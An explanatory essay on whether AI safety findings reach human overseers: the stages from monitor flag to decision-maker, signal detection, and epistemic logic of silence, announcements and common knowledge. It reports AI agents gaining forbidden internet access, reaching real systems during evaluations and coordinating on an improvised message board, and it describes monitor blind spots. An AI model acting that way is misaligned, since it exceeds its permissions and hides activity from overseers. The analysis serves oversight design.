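# What human overseers of AI systems know, and whether critical safety findings reach them

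## How a safety finding travels from a monitoring system to a person

At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, software does most of the monitoring, and the people in charge know only what the software or a colleague has passed on to them. Some of these systems are agents, which carry out a task by themselves, running programs and fetching files as they go. Around 26 May 2026, a team inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. Yet OpenAI wrote in its August incident report that on 5 and 6 July the board and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

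*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, which means an organisation has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its structure. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to guard against the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. But nobody can read everything that a large company's AI agents do in a day, so companies use monitors. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks an AI system's activity for signs of trouble. Unless a monitor can stop an action on its own, it only helps if its findings reach a person who can act on them.

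### The stages of the path

A finding is a safety-relevant fact about an AI system's behaviour or inner workings, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A finding can pass through eight stages on its way to the people who need it. Many findings skip one or two stages, and a finding can stop at any of them.

1. The event. An AI system does something that matters for safety. Some harms never take this form. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of psychological harm among people who talk to AI systems, which can continue across a whole population without any single incident to report.
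2. The record. The company's computers keep a log or a transcript, the text of what the system received, wrote and did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that turned off the filters and also the logging of whatever they flagged. Only a search through the raw transcripts could recover it.
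3. The flag. A monitor marks some activity as possibly needing attention. It cannot flag what it never examines, so much depends on coverage, the share of activity that the monitor examines. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts from its evaluations, the tests of what a model can do.
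4. The filter. A further check, usually automatic, thins out the flags. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in 2026 for signs of internet access, a simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. If a filter wrongly discards a flag, no person will normally see it.
5. The alert. The flag goes to a person. It can go to the wrong team, or to a channel that nobody reads at night.
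6. The reviewer. Someone opens the alert and judges it, if the queue allows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the case of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can work through about 50 agent runs a week. That is a hundred weeks of reading.
7. The decision-maker. A reviewer who sees the danger may have no power to stop the system, and must escalate, that is, pass the finding to someone with more authority or expertise. About half of the public safety policies that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviews describe a dedicated set-up for investigating incidents, with internal teams to review alerts. Companies may have arrangements that they do not publish.
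8. The outside party. A regulator, another company or the police may need to know. Gomez and colleagues tried out criteria for this step on ten incidents and found that they depend on the definitions and data that come before them. Where those have gaps, an incident can fail to trigger a report even though the rule itself is sound.

Besides monitors, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists staff who notice something odd in their ordinary use of a model, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users as sources of safety findings. A finding from one of these other sources is not flagged automatically, so its progress depends from the start on whom the person who noticed it tells.

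Delay can do as much damage as a finding never reaching anyone, because an agent keeps working while people deliberate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the response time into three intervals, from activity to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy, and illustrates them with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the total time came after the review began, and an instant monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

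*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. On monitoring, the evaluators would check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and whether the right people then review the flags. A company could do very well on reliability in a laboratory test and still fail the other two checks.

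### What monitors read, and when

A monitor can examine an agent's actions, its written reasoning or the activity inside the model. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how much each reveals.

At a minimum, a monitor needs access to an agent's actions. A monitor that has only the commands an agent runs will work reasonably well when a harmful command looks harmful, but poorly when the same command could have an innocent purpose. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that current models write before answering. Taylor and colleagues rate it the most informative source at present, and among the most persuasive kinds of evidence for convincing decision-makers to act. The choice of what to monitor therefore affects what happens after a finding is flagged, as well as whether it is flagged.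 A manager who reads an agent's own plan to get round a restriction has less to infer than one who reads a list of network requests. However, the same experts expect chain of thought to become a weaker source, because it depends on tendencies of today's models that further training may erode.

A model's internal activity is the numbers that pass through its network as it works. Simple detectors trained on those numbers, called probes, have begun to appear in products, while more elaborate methods remain experimental and too immature for most safety-critical uses. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a monitor for agents that uses internal activity. Just before the agent uses a tool, the monitor breaks the model's internal activity down into features. One probe uses these features to estimate whether the task needs a tool, and another to estimate how risky the action is. The estimates determine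 whether the action is allowed, sent for review, confined, or blocked until someone approves it.

Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions after the agent has carried them out. It does not slow the agent down, and a company can rerun it on old records as often as it likes, with better monitors each time. However, the harm may be complete before anyone reads the flag. Anthropic built a real-time classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI had a comparable safeguard in Codex, its coding product, where a second model reviews actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. The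 agents in the July incident ran without this safeguard.

Blocking slows the agent down, and a monitor that blocks too readily interferes with legitimate work. A monitor that blocks an action still needs to alert someone, because an agent that fails at one route may try another. A person who hears about the first attempt can stop the run or repair the environment that prompted it.

### Three conditions for a person to notice

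Gaube and colleagues hold that monitoring by people succeeds only if the information is available, the person detects it, and the person interprets it correctly. Information is available if overseers can get it in time to use it, and unavailable if it is hidden, late or scattered across several systems. Detection means noticing the relevant sign and distinguishing it from everything else on the screen, which a bad interface, a rushed schedule or poor training can prevent. Interpretation means judging how likely and how serious the trouble is. The overseer's past experience, prior beliefs and sense of the consequences of a mistaken intervention all influence that judgement.

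One example is a hospital tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. Suppose the tool's accuracy has been slipping for weeks. If the accuracy figures are in a system that the senior radiologist cannot open, the information is unavailable. If they are on a dashboard with forty other charts, the radiologist may not detect the change. A radiologist who sees the change but attributes it to a run of difficult cases has misinterpreted it.

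Human reviewers at Anthropic made a similar mistake. Automated monitors flagged flaws in some of the environments in which the company trains its models, and the flags reached the reviewers, who dismissed a number of them as false alarms. As a result, the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

A person can meet all three conditions and still be unable to do anything. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat intervention separately, as something that requires an overseer with authority, skill and willingness, and an action that would help. They also distinguish real-time overseers, who can correct or halt a single output, from developers, who watch for patterns over weeks, and compliance officers, who enforce rules. A finding often reaches one of these groups when only another can fix the cause.

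The framework came out of a research seminar and combines work from psychology, law and computer science. Its developers tried it on four cases, from hiring to insulin delivery, to see whether it exposed weak points, and it exposed some. They did not measure whether it reduces harm. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what showed that two people shared the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other.

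### Hits, misses and false alarms

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe the overseer's task using signal detection theory, which explains how people and instruments distinguish a signal from noise. When there is a real problem, raising an alarm is a hit and failing to raise one is a miss. When there is no problem, an alarm is a false alarm and the absence of one is a correct rejection. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same four outcomes but calls them true and false positives and negatives.

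Two properties of the detector determine how often each outcome occurs. Its sensitivity, written d′, is its ability to tell signal from noise. A detector with a d′ of zero does no better than guessing. Its threshold is the amount of evidence needed to raise an alarm.

Suppose a monitor gives every action a suspicion score. The scores of harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart, which is a d′ of 2. With the threshold halfway between the centres, the monitor catches 84% of the harmful actions and raises false alarms on 16% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts false alarms to about 2%, but the monitor then misses half of the harmful actions. Lowering it by one standard deviation from the midpoint catches about 98% of the harmful actions but also flags half of the harmless ones. Only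 a more sensitive detector can reduce both kinds of error. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare harmful actions are. When they are very rare, even a good monitor's alerts will mostly be false.

A high hit rate therefore means little by itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, explains its measures with the example of an overseer that has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. It rejects almost every faulty recommendation, but also more than half of the sound ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, those rates imply a d′ of about 2.1, close to that of the imaginary monitor above. The overseer therefore tells good recommendations from bad about as well as that monitor does, and its high hit rate comes mostly from a very low threshold for rejection. An overseer this suspicious will catch some errors by luck,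 so the study also records whether the overseer names the rule that the recommendation broke.

When a person works behind a monitor, both act as detectors, each with its own threshold for deciding that something is wrong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the best policy for the person, which is to conclude that there is trouble more readily after an alert than when the system has stayed quiet. This policy is sound as long as the monitor examined the activity in question. If the activity lay outside its coverage, the lack of an alert carries no information, and a person who relaxes because of it is making a mistake, even though relaxing seems sensible.

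### Four meanings of "the company knew"

When people say that a company knew about a problem, they may mean that the data existed on its computers, that someone had received the data, that someone had understood them, or that someone with the authority to act knew. A long time can pass between these stages. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed. The set included an incident from January, so the data had existed for about seven months without anyone knowing what was in them.

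The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed valid flags had received the data but had not understood them. OpenAI's account shows that a team had seen the agents' activity by late May, but not that anyone on the team understood what it meant. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what it meant.

News reports often don't distinguish between seeing a warning sign, missing it, and failing to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says in its headline that the company "saw" the signs, and in its first sentence that it "missed and failed to act on" several of them. Each description may be true of somebody at OpenAI, but missing a sign and failing to act on one need different fixes. A better monitor would have done little about a sign that a team had already seen.

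## What one operator knows when a warning light is dark

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, defines "know" precisely enough to work out what a person may conclude when a monitor raises no alert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the modern subject to G. H. von Wright's work of 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Computer scientists later used it to analyse networks of machines that each have only part of the information. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013), Moses and Shamo applied it to people who supervise machines, with examples such as a driver whose car has a warning light for low brake fluid.

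### Possible worlds and the operator K

A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as the question is concerned. Two facts matter to the driver, whether the brake fluid is low and whether the sensor works, so there are four possible worlds. The light comes on only when the fluid is low and the sensor works.

| World | Brake fluid | Sensor | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | working | lit |
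| B | low | broken | dark |
| C | sufficient | working | dark |
| D | sufficient | broken | dark |

The driver can see the light but not the fluid or the sensor, so she can tell world A from the others but cannot tell B, C and D apart.

A person knows a statement p, written K p, when p is true in every world that she cannot tell apart from the actual one. If the light is lit, only A is possible, so the driver knows that the fluid is low and that the sensor works. If the light is dark, B is still possible, and the fluid is low in B, so she does not know that the fluid is sufficient. She knows only that either the fluid is sufficient or the sensor is broken.

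Even if nothing is wrong and the actual world is C, the driver does not know that she has enough brake fluid. She believes it, and she is right, but in B she would see the same dark light and believe the same thing.

Now suppose that a mechanic tested the sensor this morning and told her that it works. She can rule out B and D, which leaves only C, so she knows that the fluid is sufficient. Another driver with an identical car and an identical dark light would not know this if nobody had told her that her sensor works. As Moses and Shamo point out, a dark light on a reliable sensor shows that the fluid is above the critical level, but the fluid may still be leaking.

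Under this definition, whatever a person knows is true, because nobody can tell the actual world apart from itself. Being unable to tell worlds apart is also symmetric and transitive, so a person who does not know something knows that she does not know it. Logicians call this principle negative introspection. It is controversial, and Hintikka rejected it. A driver who has never thought about the sensor may well think she knows that the fluid is fine, even if she does not know it.

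Most overseers watch a stream of events rather than a single light. *Do What You Know* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2021) describes a supervisor who sees only certain kinds of event. The supervisor knows a statement only if it is true after every sequence of events that would have looked the same. For example, a supervisor who sees programs start and stop, but not which files they fetch, cannot tell whether a run fetched a forbidden file.

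### When silence is evidence

A dark warning light is like a message that does not arrive, which computer scientists have studied. If two machines share a clock and messages take a limited time to arrive, one machine can inform the other by sending nothing. Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022) worked out how much the receiver can learn this way in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*. Silence carries information only if the sender would have sent a message at that moment under some circumstances. When an Anthropic setting turned off both the filters and the logging of what they flagged, an empty log carried no information, because it would have looked the same whatever the models had done.

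If the sender may have failed, a receiver who gets no alert can know at most that either the sender has failed or all is well, which is the driver's weaker conclusion. A receiver who also knows that the sender was working can conclude that all is well. The time limit also matters, because without one the receiver can't tell a late alert from one that was never sent.

A driver can learn from dark warning lights without knowing that any particular sensor works. Suppose her car has two fluid sensors, each with its own light, and she knows that at most one of them can be broken. If both lights are dark, she knows that the fluid is sufficient, because at least one sensor works and would have lit its light if the fluid were low. Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, call such a group of sensors a silent choir. If up to f members can fail, the silence of f + 1 is enough. They also proved a converse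 for facts that start out private to one machine. When nothing has failed and no chain of messages reaches the receiver, the receiver can know the fact only if at least f + 1 machines have learned it, since any smaller group might have crashed before passing on bad news.

These conclusions depend on the limit on failures. Two brake sensors on the same fuse can fail together, and a driver who assumes they are independent will confidently draw a false conclusion. The same is true of two software monitors that one setting can switch off.

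A designer could also reverse the light, so that a green lamp comes on only when the sensor works and the fluid is sufficient. The driver would then know the fluid is sufficient when the lamp is lit, provided that a broken sensor cannot light it, and would have reason to stop and look when it is dark. However, the signal would have to run all the time. Goren and Moses describe silence as a way to reduce signaling in the ordinary case by requiring more of it in the rare one.

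### The same light with probabilities

The operator K depends only on which worlds the driver cannot rule out, not on how likely they are. Adding probabilities lets us distinguish likely worlds from unlikely ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance of low fluid and an independent 5% chance of a broken sensor.

Take 10,000 such cars. In 100 of them the fluid is low. The sensor works in 95 of those, and their lights come on, while the other 5 stay dark. The lights are also dark in the 9,900 cars with enough fluid. That makes 9,905 dark lights, 5 of them in cars with low fluid, or about 0.05%. The dark light has lowered the chance of a fault to about a twentieth of what it was. In general, if f is the chance of a fault and b the chance of a broken sensor, the chance of a fault behind a dark light is

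fb / (1 − f(1 − b)).

If the sensor is as likely to be broken as not, the chance of low fluid when the light is dark is about 0.5%. If the sensor is certainly off, all 10,000 lights are dark and 100 of the cars have low fluid, so the chance is still 1%. A driver who assumes the usual 5% chance of a broken sensor when somebody has disconnected hers will therefore underestimate her risk about twentyfold.

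She is also unlikely to discover the mistake by watching the light. Of the 9,905 dark lights, 500 belong to broken sensors, so seeing a dark light only raises the chance that her sensor is broken from 5% to 5.05%. She can detect a dead sensor only if a fault occurs and the light stays dark, and even then she has to learn of the fault in some other way. When faults are rare, she should expect much the same months of darkness from a good sensor as from a dead one. The practical remedy is to cause or simulate a fault and see whether the light comes on.

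Whether 0.05% is low enough to drive depends on the rule the driver has to follow. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) sets out a principle he calls the knowledge of preconditions. If an agent may perform an action only when p is true, then it may perform the action only when it knows p. If it acts without knowing p, then p is false in some situation that it can't distinguish from its own, and it would act there too and break the rule. His example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to refuse Alice, even though her balance is large.

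Under the rule "never drive with low brake fluid", then, a driver whose sensor might be broken must stay at home. Few people would accept a rule that strict. A rule that tolerates a 0.1% chance of a fault would let her drive, but she would still have to know that the chance is below 0.1%, which requires a trustworthy figure for how often the sensor fails. An overseer who tolerates some risk therefore still has to know how reliable the monitor is.

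### Soundness and adequacy

So far, we have assumed that the driver reasons perfectly but has limited information. Moses and Shamo wanted to model operators who also have limited time and reasoning ability, and who sometimes believe false things. They describe what such an operator knows in three steps.

This account of the operator's knowledge starts with explicit knowledge, which is whatever the display shows, assuming that the display is clear and the operator reads it correctly. It then adds automatic knowledge, the conclusions a trained person draws without effort, such as which of two numbers is larger. Finally, the operator applies the if-then rules of her mental model, which is her beliefs about how the system behaves. She may apply these rules only once, so she can't use their conclusions to draw further ones.

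A pilot on final approach sees from her display that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up. She recognizes at once that the aircraft is not ready to land. She knows from training that an aircraft in this condition must climb away and try again, so she concludes that she must do so. Working out next that a second approach would use too much fuel would take another round of deduction, which the model does not allow her. Moses and Shamo defend this restriction by arguing that operators of fast-moving systems have to decide quickly.

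They call the result bounded knowledge. Unlike K, it can be false, so they set two standards for it.

An operator's knowledge is sound if, in every state the system can reach, everything she takes from the display, directly or automatically, is true and every rule in her mental model holds. With a faulty brake-fluid warning light, a driver's knowledge can fail this standard. When the fluid is critically low, she sees a dark light, applies the rule that a dark light means enough fluid, and wrongly concludes that the level is fine.

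An operator's knowledge is adequate if it is sound and she also recognises every unacceptable state as unacceptable. Moses and Shamo imagine a cost-cutting designer who reasons that wheels are either up or down, and so gives the pilot a single "wheels up" indicator. When the indicator is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, and the pilot may land only if they are locked. The display is never false, but she cannot tell when the wheels are still moving and landing is dangerous.

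No mental model works for the driver with the doubtful sensor. If she takes a dark light to mean the fluid is sufficient, she is wrong in world B. If she takes it to mean the fluid is low, she catches every fault but is wrong in C and D, where she stops unnecessarily. If she draws no conclusion, she believes nothing false but misses the fault in B. No other rule would help, because she would have to draw different conclusions from the same dark light.

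Moses and Shamo proved this in general. A bounded conclusion depends only on what the operator has in front of her, so she draws it in every state that looks the same to her. If her knowledge is sound, the conclusion is true in all of those states, which is what it means to know it in the sense of K. So if a dangerous state looks just like a safe one to her, no mental model can make her knowledge both sound and adequate. Fixing this requires changing what she sees, not training her better.

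Moses and Shamo's main case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator went back and edited the treatment values so quickly that the machine never registered the edit. The screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready, but the machine treated the patient using the old ones. Moses and Shamo compare this with a run in which the machine does register the edit. The operator's screen is the same in both, so she could not have known that anything was wrong. They propose a signal that shows when the machine has processed the latest values, and argue that it would make her knowledge sound and adequate.

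The analysis shows that the method can represent a real failure. It is much weaker evidence that an engineer could use the method to find an unknown one, because the modeled system is small and investigators had found the cause long before. Moses and Shamo also warn against adding an indicator for every fact an operator might need.

### Does anyone know everything that follows?

The standard objection to K is that it implies people know far more than they do. If p is true in every world that a person cannot rule out, then everything that follows from p is also true in those worlds, so she knows all of it. She also knows every truth of logic, since those hold in all worlds. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Moses and Shamo cite a remark by the logician Kurt Konolige that a chess player with unlimited reasoning ability would know the result of a game right after the first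 move. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) states a counterpart for ignorance, that a person who is not ignorant of a fact is not ignorant of any of its consequences either.

This is a serious defect for oversight, because it implies that an engineer who received an agent's complete log would immediately know every danger that followed from it. There would be no difference between having the data and understanding it.

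Hintikka recognized in 1962 that someone may know p and fail to see that p entails q, particularly when both are complicated. He argued that it would be indefensible for such a person to deny q. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics found the word "indefensible" unfair to people whose only failing was a limited capacity to reason.

Later logicians changed the definition of knowledge instead. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of doing so:

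- The syntactic approach simply lists the statements that a person knows. The bounded knowledge of Moses and Shamo belongs here, with a recipe for producing the list.
- Awareness logic keeps K but adds that the person must be aware of the statement.
- In algorithmic knowledge, a person knows a statement if the procedure she uses to check it returns "yes".
- The impossible-worlds approach lets her treat as possible some worlds that contain a hidden contradiction, which she has not had the time or skill to detect.

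Halpern and Pucella show that all four approaches can describe the same states of knowledge if a person is allowed to consider no world possible. If she has to consider at least one world possible, as she does when probabilities are involved, the approaches can no longer all describe the same states, and the choice between them depends on the application.

Other models limit how much reasoning an agent can do. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) describes logics with numbered belief levels, where a low level allows only reasoning that takes little computation but should still be enough for the everyday problems of a person or a robot. *Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) limits how many layers of "she knows that he knows" an agent can handle, which matters mainly in groups.

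For each of these models, somebody has to decide how much a person can work out, and logic cannot settle that. Moses and Shamo leave open how many separate deductions an operator can make in one round.

But logical omniscience is much less of a problem when the question is what an operator cannot know. If even a perfect reasoner could not tell a dangerous state from a safe one from the display, a human operator cannot either. An analysis with K can therefore prove that a reviewer's screen leaves out something essential. To find out whether a screen that passes is good enough, a company has to test it with its reviewers.

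## How an announcement changes what a team knows

At an AI company, a finding usually has to pass between people, and what they can do with it depends partly on what each person knows about what the others know. Imagine a team of three: a reviewer who reads flagged transcripts, a security lead who controls the network, and a decision-maker who can order a test to stop. Let p be the statement "the test run crossed its boundary", and suppose p is true.

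### Distributed, mutual and common knowledge

The reviewer saw that the run contacted a particular server, but he doesn't know whose it is. The security lead knows that this server is outside the test's boundary, but she doesn't know that the run contacted it. Neither knows that the run contacted a server outside the boundary, although they could work it out by comparing notes. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know the fact. The paper uses the term "fact discovery" for the process of going from distributed knowledge of a fact to someone knowing it.

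Suppose the reviewer looks up the server's owner and now knows p. He could send a private message to the security lead, who replies at once. He could email both colleagues, who read the email but do not answer. Or he could tell them both on a group call.

| What the reviewer does | Who knows p | What the reviewer knows about the others | What the decision-maker knows about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
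| Private message to the security lead, with a reply | Reviewer and security lead | The security lead knows p | Nothing |
| Email to both, unanswered | All three | Nothing, since either may have left it unread | The reviewer knows p, but the security lead may not |
| Statement on a call | All three | Both know p | Both know p, and both know that she does |

After the email, all three know p, which is called mutual knowledge and written E p ("everyone knows p"). But the reviewer cannot tell whether his colleagues have opened the email, so he does not know that everyone knows p, and E E p (or E²p) is false. He must either phone people who may already know or leave them to find out for themselves.

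After the call, everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. This is common knowledge:

C p = E p and E²p and E³p and …

We can use possible worlds to check whether a proposition p is common knowledge. From the actual world, we can move to any world that some member of the team cannot rule out. If that world were actual, some member might be unable to rule out further worlds, and we can move to those too, and so on for any number of steps. If p is true in every world we can reach, it is common knowledge. After the email, two steps are enough to reach a world where p is false. The reviewer cannot rule out that the decision-maker has not opened her email, and if she had not opened it, she could not rule out that the run stayed inside its boundary.

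Halpern and Moses note that all these levels of knowledge coincide for processors that share one memory and base what they know on its contents. A shared incident log has the same effect only among people who are certain to be reading it.

### Announcements delete worlds

A public announcement is a true statement that everyone hears and that everyone knows everyone has heard. *Going Deep Inside Public Announcement Logic* (Lerouvillois and Straßburger, 2026) describes the logic of such announcements as the simplest and most studied of a family of logics about communication. Its central idea is that we can find out what people know after someone announces A by deleting every possible world in which A is false and leaving everything else as it was.

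Before the call, the decision-maker considers two worlds possible, one in which the run crossed its boundary and one in which it did not. On the call, the reviewer announces that the run crossed its boundary, which rules out the second world for everyone. The decision-maker now knows that the run crossed its boundary, and everyone knows that she knows.

Logicians write [A]B for "if A is true, then B is true after someone announces A". Let p mean "the run crossed its boundary" and K p mean "the decision-maker knows that p". Van Ditmarsch (2025) contrasts p → K p with [p]K p. The first formula means that if the run crossed its boundary, she knows it, which is not true in general. The second means that if the run crossed its boundary, she knows it after someone announces it, which is always true for a plain fact like p.

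The main law of the logic connects what a person will know after an announcement with what she knows before it:

[A]K B ↔ (A → K[A]B)

The left side means that the decision-maker knows B after A is announced. The right side means that if A is true, she already knows that B would be true after A was announced. The two sides are equivalent, so what she learns from an announcement depends on what she already knows would be true after it.

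For instance, let p be "the run crossed its boundary" and B be "the passwords in the test environment need replacing". Suppose the decision-maker knows that any run that crosses the boundary exposes those passwords. She then knows that if p is true, B is true, so when the reviewer truthfully announces p, she learns B as well. A decision-maker without that background would learn only that the run crossed its boundary, so a reviewer who wants her to replace the passwords should mention them.

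*Dynamic Hypersequents for Public Announcement Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2025) lists this law as one of several reduction axioms. Under another, an announcement does not change plain facts, so talking about the server does not move it. Under a third, two announcements in a row are equivalent to a single, more complicated one. Applying the axioms repeatedly turns any formula about announcements into one about present knowledge alone, although the result can be exponentially longer.

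The reduction fails once common knowledge is included. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, prove that some formulas combining announcements with common knowledge have no equivalent without announcements. So what will be common knowledge after the call can't always be stated in terms of what the team knows and commonly knows now.

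### Saying what everybody already knows

Announcing something can be useful even when everyone in the room already knows it. The standard demonstration is the muddy children puzzle, versions of which have appeared in puzzle books since at least the 1930s.

Ada and Ben have mud on their foreheads, and Cleo does not. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then asks repeatedly whether they know if they are muddy, and each time all three answer simultaneously. The children are truthful and reason perfectly, and all of them know this about each other. All three answer no the first time, and Ada and Ben answer yes the second time.

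Write each world as three digits for Ada, Ben and Cleo, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. The actual world is 110.

| Moment | Worlds that remain |
|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| After "at least one of you is muddy" | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| After all three answer no | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| After Ada and Ben answer yes and Cleo answers no | 110 |

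The first round of answers rules out 100, 010 and 001, because in each of those worlds the one muddy child would have seen two clean faces and answered yes. Before that round, Ada could not tell 110 from 010. With 010 ruled out, she knows that she is muddy, and Ben reasons the same way about 100. Cleo still cannot tell 110 from 111. But in 111 nobody would know after one round, so when Ada and Ben answer yes in the second round, she learns that she is clean.

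All three children could see mud before their father spoke, so his statement told them nothing new about the mud, but it changed what they knew about each other's knowledge. Before he spoke, Ada saw mud only on Ben and thought she might be clean. If she had been clean, Ben would have seen no mud and would not have known whether anyone was muddy. So although all three children knew that someone was muddy, Ada did not know that Ben knew it.

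Suppose the father had asked his question without making the announcement. In each of the eight worlds, every child would see the same thing whether or not their own forehead was muddy, so no child would know if it was. All three would answer no whichever world was actual. Their answers would rule out no worlds, however often he asked, just as a disconnected sensor's silence carries no information about the brake fluid. Halpern and Moses add that telling each child in private what he had announced would not have helped.

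Van Ditmarsch observes that any announcement ruling out exactly one of the eight worlds will work, even one about the absence of mud, such as "not all three of you are muddy".

Suppose the reviewer, the security lead and the decision-maker have each read the same alert alone, and the security lead has left the network connected. The decision-maker might think this is because she hasn't seen the alert. Once the reviewer has said p aloud to both of them on a call, the decision-maker can rule that out. If the network stays connected afterwards, the security lead either thinks the crossing is harmless or has not made up her mind, and the decision-maker can ask her which.

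But inferences from what other people fail to do are fragile. Ada can learn from Ben's "no" only because she is certain he would have worked out the answer if he could. If he might have been daydreaming, she learns much less from it. The chain of reasoning also grows with the number of muddy children. With ten, nobody can answer yes until the tenth round, and few teams could keep up the reasoning for that long.

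### An announcement that makes itself false

Suppose the reviewer opens the call by telling the decision-maker, "The run crossed its boundary, and you do not know it." In symbols, this is p ∧ ¬K p. The sentence is true when he begins to speak. His announcement rules out the possibility that the run stayed inside its boundary, so she now knows p and the second half of the sentence becomes false.

Sentences of this form are named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p". Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, explains why nobody can know such a sentence about herself. If the decision-maker knew the sentence, she would know both p and that she does not know p. Whatever a person knows is true, so she would both know p and not know it.

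Logicians call a statement successful if it is still true after being announced. Statements of plain fact about the run are successful, but statements about who knows what often are not, and the puzzle depends on this. When Ada first says "I do not know whether I am muddy", it is true, but it becomes false as soon as she has heard the others' answers.

Incident records contain many sentences that can become false when someone reads them. "The leadership is not yet aware of this" goes out of date when a member of the leadership reads it, unlike a sentence about which server the run contacted. Anyone who later wants to reconstruct who knew what will need to know when each of these sentences was written and when each person read it.

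### Why acknowledgements never settle the matter

Asking for a reply to his unanswered email would help the reviewer. But the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978, shows that when any message might be lost, no number of replies can make what the email said common knowledge, meaning that both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back to confirm. B does not know that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that too. Every confirmation needs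 another, so the generals never attack, even if the messenger gets through every time.

Halpern and Moses prove this by induction on the number of messages delivered. If none are delivered, B has not heard of the plan, so there is no joint attack. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough for a joint attack. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message did not arrive, so one fewer message would have been enough. Repeating the argument implies that zero messages would be enough, which contradicts the first case.

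They also explain the result in terms of knowledge, first proving that whenever the generals attack, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. They then prove that if messages can always fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. (If both generals can see the same clock, for example, the time is common knowledge without any messages.) Each delivered message moves the world in which B never heard of the plan one step further away, but that world can always still be reached.

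Halpern and Moses show that the generals cannot guarantee even that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack. They can, however, make it unlikely that one attacks alone. If each messenger has a one in ten chance of failing, A could send five and attack at dawn whatever happens, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If the messengers fail independently, A attacks alone only once in 100,000 times. Five emails sent through the same mail server would give much less assurance, because a single fault in the server could stop them all.

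Even when every message is sure to arrive, uncertainty about when it arrives can prevent common knowledge. Suppose each message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and neither person can tell which. The sender has to wait a second before she knows that the receiver has the message. He does not know when she sent it, so it takes another second before she knows that he knows that she knows he has it. Each further level takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that, on the usual definition, even a video meeting cannot make anything common knowledge, because the delay on the line varies. Strictly speaking, then, the reviewer's call does not create common knowledge either.

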